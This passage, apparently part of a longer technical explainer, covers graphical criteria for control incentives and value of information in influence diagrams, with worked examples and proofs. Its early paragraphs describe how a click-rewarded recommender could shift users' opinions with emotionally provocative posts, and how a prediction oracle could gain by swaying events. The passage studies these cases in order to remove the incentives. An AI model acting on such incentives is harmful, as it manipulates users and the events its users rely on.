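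The graph permits such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. This criterion doesn't need the minimal reduction, because removing nonrequisite observations deletes only arrows into the decision, and a path that starts at the decision can't return to it in an acyclic graph.

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts can change users' opinions, which affect what users click on. Controlling a user's original opinions can have value, but the system has no instrumental control incentive for them, because they were formed before it showed any posts. It can have such an incentive for the opinions users hold after seeing the posts. For example, the system might show posts that provoke strong emotions if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

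One proposal is to reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, instead of actual clicks. This removes the path from posts through changed opinions to the reward, while the reward still favors posts that users like. But the model must predict what users would click on if they still held their original opinions. If its predictions include the effects of earlier posts on those opinions, the path returns.

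The same criterion explains Stuart Armstrong's proposal for systems that answer questions about the future. If a trusted system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and make the prediction come true. A system rewarded for correct answers could therefore benefit from influencing events.

Under Armstrong's proposal, a random draw determines whether people read the answer. If they do, the reward is always zero, so events can't affect it. If nobody reads the answer, the reward depends on whether the answer turns out to be correct, but the answer can't affect events. Neither case has a directed path from the answer through events to the reward.

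The criterion can't measure how strong an incentive is. A recommender whose posts barely change users' opinions can have the same diagram as one whose posts change them greatly. To compare the gain from changing users' opinions with the gain from showing them posts they already like, designers would need to estimate both.

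## Does the test still work when there are several decisions?

With several decisions, the test still rejects only observations that the agent can ignore without loss, but one round of tests can miss some of these observations. An observation can seem useful for an early decision only because a link carries it to a later decision, and that link may be redundant. Removing the rejected links and testing again fixes this.

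### Why one round is not enough

Suppose a diner notices the colour of the tablecloth, X, then chooses a dish, D1, and then a wine, D2, remembering both the colour and the dish. The diner's enjoyment, U, depends only on the dish and the wine. The arrows are X → D1, X → D2, D1 → D2, D1 → U and D2 → U.

To test X for the dish, we mark D1 and search backwards from U. Since D2 is unmarked, the search passes through it to X, so X is requisite. To test X for the wine, we mark both decisions. The search now stops at each of them, so X is nonrequisite for the wine and we delete X → D2. When we test X for the dish again, the search still reaches D2, but from there it can go only to D1, where it stops. X is therefore now nonrequisite for the dish as well.

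The first result allowed for the possibility that the diner matches the wine to the tablecloth. The colour would then help the diner predict the wine and choose a dish that goes with it. But the diner does not need to choose the wine that way, and the graph shows this only after we delete X → D2.

### What Bayes-ball misses

Shachter's version of Bayes-ball for several decisions starts with the last decision and works backwards. After finding the requisite observations for one decision, it searches from them, and from any further payoffs downstream, to find the requisite observations for the previous decision. But the earlier decision may not influence some of these starting points.

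The experimenter in the earlier example has some historical data, designs an experiment and later chooses an action. If the experimenter will learn the true state of the world before acting, the state is the only requisite observation for the action. When the algorithm then examines the design decision, it searches from the state and finds the historical data, which carry information about the state. But the design affects neither the state nor the benefit of the action, so the best design is the cheapest one, regardless of the historical data.

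For example, suppose the state is equally likely to be good or bad, the best action yields 10 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, and the data indicate the right state with probability 0.8. The experimenter expects a benefit of 8 if the data indicate a good state and 2 if they indicate a bad one, but the same design is cheapest in both cases.

Nielsen and Jensen gave an example of this gap in 1999 and explained that it occurs because the search finds everything that affects the best expected payoff, including things that don't affect the choice. Shachter had already acknowledged the problem at the end of the Bayes-ball article, using the experimenter as the example.

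Nielsen and Jensen solve this by working out which payoffs are relevant to each decision. A payoff is relevant if the decision can affect it without going through an information link. It is also relevant if it matters to a later decision for which the agent will need to know the earlier choice or something else that choice affects. An observation can then matter because it carries information about a relevant payoff, or because it helps the agent anticipate a later decision that shares such a payoff. These rules refer to one another, but each step moves to a later decision, so the procedure eventually stops.

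### Removing links repeatedly

Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed a simpler procedure in 2000. They apply the ordinary test to each information link, delete those that are nonrequisite, and repeat until no such links remain.

In the experimenter's problem, we first delete the links from the historical data, the design and the result into the action. The design could influence the benefit only through these links, so the benefit is no longer downstream of the design. Cost is then the only payoff to consider, and the historical data are nonrequisite for the design.

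In *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, Lauritzen and Nilsson prove that this is safe. If we fix the rules for all decisions except one, those decisions behave like chance nodes, and the single-decision argument applies. Whatever the fixed rules are, the agent can do equally well at the remaining decision without the rejected observation. This holds even when the fixed rules are optimal, so deleting the link does not lower the maximum expected utility.

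Removing nonrequisite links in any order produces the same final graph, the minimal reduction. Deleting a link into one decision can close paths that matter for another, but it can't open any. If two nonrequisite links lead into the same decision, the intersection property guarantees that deleting one leaves the other nonrequisite. A nonrequisite link therefore stays nonrequisite until we remove it.

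The order does affect the amount of work. For a large class of diagrams, one pass is enough if it starts with the last decision and works backwards. In the diner's problem, we would test the wine first and then the dish, and would not need to repeat either test. In an example with four decisions, Nilsson and Lauritzen removed three links this way. Their method then needed tables over at most four variables, whereas an older method applied to the original diagram needed a table over six variables.

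Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) still remove nonrequisite links as a standard step before converting influence diagrams into problems for general-purpose optimisation software. They warn that these links can matter if the agent cares about more than expected utility, for instance if it must keep the probability of some outcome below a limit.

Suppose a risky option has utility 10 but causes an accident with probability 0.1, a safe option has utility 0, and the probability of an accident must not exceed 0.05. An agent that can't randomise has to choose the safe option. But if it sees the result of an unrelated fair coin toss, it can take the risk only on heads, which meets the limit and gives an expected utility of 5. The soundness argument doesn't apply here because it assumes the agent can choose separately for each observed value, whereas the limit covers heads and tails together.

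### Limited memory and solubility

Traditional influence diagrams assume no forgetting, so at each decision the agent remembers all its earlier choices and everything it knew when it made them. Lauritzen and Nilsson drop this assumption in their limited-memory influence diagrams. The agent knows only what the information links show, so a diagram can represent a forgetful agent or a team whose members don't share everything they know.

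In their example, a pig breeder sells a pig after four months, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it is ill. In each of the first three months, a vet gives the pig an imperfect test for the disease and can give it an injection that costs 100 kroner. A breeder who keeps records can use all the earlier results and treatments, while one who keeps none knows only the latest result.

| | With records | Without records |
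|---|---|---|
| Combinations of observed values in the third month | 32 | 2 |
| Deterministic policies over three months | about 4.4 trillion | 64 |
| Best expected payoff (kroner) | 729 | 727 |

The graphical test keeps every link to the earlier results and treatments because they all provide information about the pig's hidden state of health, but that information is worth only about 2 kroner in total.

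Forgetting can also make it harder to find the best policy. The probability that a pig with a positive test is ill depends on how likely it was to be ill before the test, which depends on the earlier treatment rules. A breeder without records may therefore need to know the rules for the first two months to find the best rule for the third.

A diagram is soluble if this problem doesn't arise. To check, we add a parent Πi to each decision Di, which represents the rule that the agent follows there. The diagram is soluble if we can order the decisions so that, for every i,

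{Π1, …, Πi−1} ⊥ U(Di) | Pa(Di) ∪ {Di}

In some influence diagrams, once the agent knows its current observations and choice, knowing the earlier decision rules would give it no more information about the payoffs it can still affect. It can then optimise the last decision first and work backwards. For these diagrams, a single backward pass finds the minimal reduction.

Every diagram with no forgetting is soluble, because the remembered choices and observations block all paths from the earlier rules. A diagram with some forgetting can also be soluble. For example, when the experimenter learns the true state before acting, the experimenter's diagram is soluble even if the historical data, the design and the result are forgotten.

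The diagram for the breeder without records is insoluble, so Lauritzen and Nilsson improved one rule at a time until no single change helped. This method can miss a better combination of rules. To see how much they could have missed, they gave the breeder enough extra information to make the problem soluble, which raised the best expected payoff to 732 kroner. Their policy's expected payoff was therefore at most 5 kroner below that of the best policy without the extra information. A check of all 64 policies confirmed that theirs was the best.

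### Completeness for soluble diagrams

Repeated removal was known to be sound, but for two decades nobody had a valid proof that it was complete. Nielsen and Jensen's attempted proof for several decisions had the flaws described earlier. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt gave a valid proof in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022). They showed that if a link from a chance node to a decision survives in the minimal reduction of a soluble diagram, the observation has positive value in at least one model that fits the graph.

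These authors credit Nilsson and Lauritzen with the repeated-removal criterion, and Fagiuoli and Zaffalon with identifying "structurally redundant" nodes under no forgetting. Lauritzen and Nilsson state more precisely that their definition of a nonrequisite observation matches Fagiuoli and Zaffalon's 1998 definition for traditional influence diagrams with a single utility node. Nielsen and Jensen don't cite the 1998 paper.

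The main difficulty in the completeness proof is that a later decision can make an earlier observation unnecessary. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin Z, coded as 0 or 1, at both of two decisions, and earns 1 for naming the result at the second. The agent could use the first decision to pass the result on to the second, but doesn't need to, because it sees the coin again. Showing that seeing Z at the first decision can be valuable requires a model in which the agent has a reason to use Z there.

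Carey and colleagues restate the solution using a small example with two hidden bits, Q0 and Q1, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

1. At the first decision, the agent sees Z and picks 0 or 1.
2. If it picks 0, it will see Q0 at the second decision. If it picks 1, it will see Q1.
3. At the second decision, the agent knows Z, its earlier pick and the revealed bit. It names one of the hidden bits and states its value.
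4. It earns 1 if the number of the bit it names equals Z, and another 1 if the value it states is correct.

An agent that sees Z at the first decision can reveal the bit it will need to name, so it always earns 2. Without Z, it has to guess which bit to reveal. Suppose it always picks 0, which is as good as any other rule.

| Is Z seen at the first decision? | Z | Revealed bit | Best answer at the second decision | Expected payoff |
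|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | Q0 | Name Q0 and give its value | 2 |
| Yes | 1 | Q1 | Name Q1 and give its value | 2 |
| No | 0 | Q0 | Name Q0 and give its value | 2 |
| No | 1 | Q0 | Name Q1 and guess its value | 1.5 |

In the last row, the agent could instead name Q0 and give its value, but this would earn only 1. Its best expected payoff without Z is therefore 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so seeing Z at the first decision is worth 0.25.

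For larger diagrams, van Merwijk and colleagues repeat this idea, starting with an info path and a control path for the observation in question. If these paths pass through other information links, each of those links gets its own pair of paths, and so on. Such paths always exist because every link in the minimal reduction is requisite. Some would be missing from the diner's original graph, where the path from the tablecloth to the diner's enjoyment runs through a redundant link.

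The paths can overlap, so the proof first uses a separate copy of each node for each role it plays. It then works backwards from the last decision to show that the agent must pass on the right information at every step. Finally, it merges the copies by letting each original node carry several values at once, which preserves the value of the observation.

The test for several decisions was developed because many AI systems, including those trained by reinforcement learning, act repeatedly. Applied to a model of a system that receives suggestions from a human at each step, it shows that the suggestions can be valuable, because the system can learn from them what to aim for. PyCID, an open-source program for analysing influence diagrams, includes the test.

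### Remembering earlier decisions

The 2022 theorem covers only observations of chance nodes, because the test can keep a useless link from one decision to another. In the diner's problem, the test keeps the link from the dish to the wine because the dish directly affects the diner's enjoyment. But the diner can choose the best combination in advance, say fish with white wine, and then order the wine without remembering the dish.

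More generally, an agent that remembers everything it observed at an earlier decision doesn't need to remember its choice, because it can work it out from its own rule. But keeping the link from the earlier choice to the later one can make the problem easier to solve. If we delete the link from the dish to the wine, the best wine depends on the rule for choosing the dish and vice versa, so the diagram is no longer soluble. The diner then has to compare whole meals instead of first finding the best wine for each dish.

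A remembered decision can be valuable if it carries information that the agent has otherwise forgotten. In an example from Carey and colleagues, the agent sees a fair coin at the first decision but remembers only its own choice at the second. It earns 1 if its second choice matches the coin. It can always earn 1 by copying the coin at the first decision and repeating that choice at the second. If it can't remember its first choice, it can expect only 0.5, so the memory is worth 0.5.

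This diagram is insoluble. The agent could equally well choose the opposite of the coin at the first decision and reverse that choice at the second, so it has to know which rule it followed at the first decision to interpret the remembered choice.

### Insoluble diagrams

For insoluble diagrams, repeated removal is still sound, but Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 paper gives a stronger criterion. It uses the fact that a decision is predictable if everything the agent observes when making it is already known. The dish is predictable once we remove the irrelevant tablecloth, so the criterion can reject the link from the dish to the wine. It doesn't reject the remembered choice in the coin example, because that choice depends on a coin toss the agent no longer knows.

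Lee and Bareinboim proved that their criterion is sound. It rejects a set of observations only if several conditions all hold. The first is that the payoff is d-separated from the rules at the decisions concerned, given those decisions, the observations the agent keeps, and any decisions that these make predictable.

In 2024, Carey and colleagues proved a partial converse. Suppose every decision can affect the payoff, every observation is requisite by the ordinary test, and the first condition fails for every information link. Then each observation is material in some model that fits the graph. This result covers remembered decisions and many insoluble diagrams, but it doesn't prove that the whole criterion is complete.

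The proof needed new models because an agent can use one decision to pass information to another. Suppose an agent sees Z and Z XOR Q at one decision. At a later decision, it sees Z and its earlier choice, and must name the hidden bit Q. In the single-decision construction, it would need Z to work out Q. Here it can work out Q at the earlier decision and record the answer in its choice, so Z has no value at the later one.

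Carey and colleagues solve this by hiding more information than the message can carry. There are two hidden bits, and Z determines which one the agent sees at the earlier decision. The message is limited to one bit, but at the later decision the agent must name one of the hidden bits and give its value. If the agent sees Z at that point, it knows which bit it saw earlier and the message can supply the value, so it always earns 1. Without Z, the message would have to convey both which bit the agent saw and its value, which one bit cannot do. The best expected payoff without Z is 0.75, so Z is worth 0.25.

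The other conditions in Lee and Bareinboim's criterion are harder to handle. They require an ordering of the variables in which each observation the agent keeps is independent of the earlier discarded observations and rules, given the earlier choices and the other observations it keeps. Carey and colleagues showed that suitable info and control paths exist when these conditions fail, but they could not always use these paths to build a model in which the observation has value.

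In one of their diagrams, Carey and colleagues tried to make an observation valuable by adding noise to the only other source of the same information. But the agent could split the information between two other decisions, so that the XOR of the two choices revealed it but neither choice did alone. The agent could then recover the information at the later decision without the observation. Carey and colleagues left open whether a different model would make the observation valuable, or whether it is useless in every model and the criterion fails to detect this.
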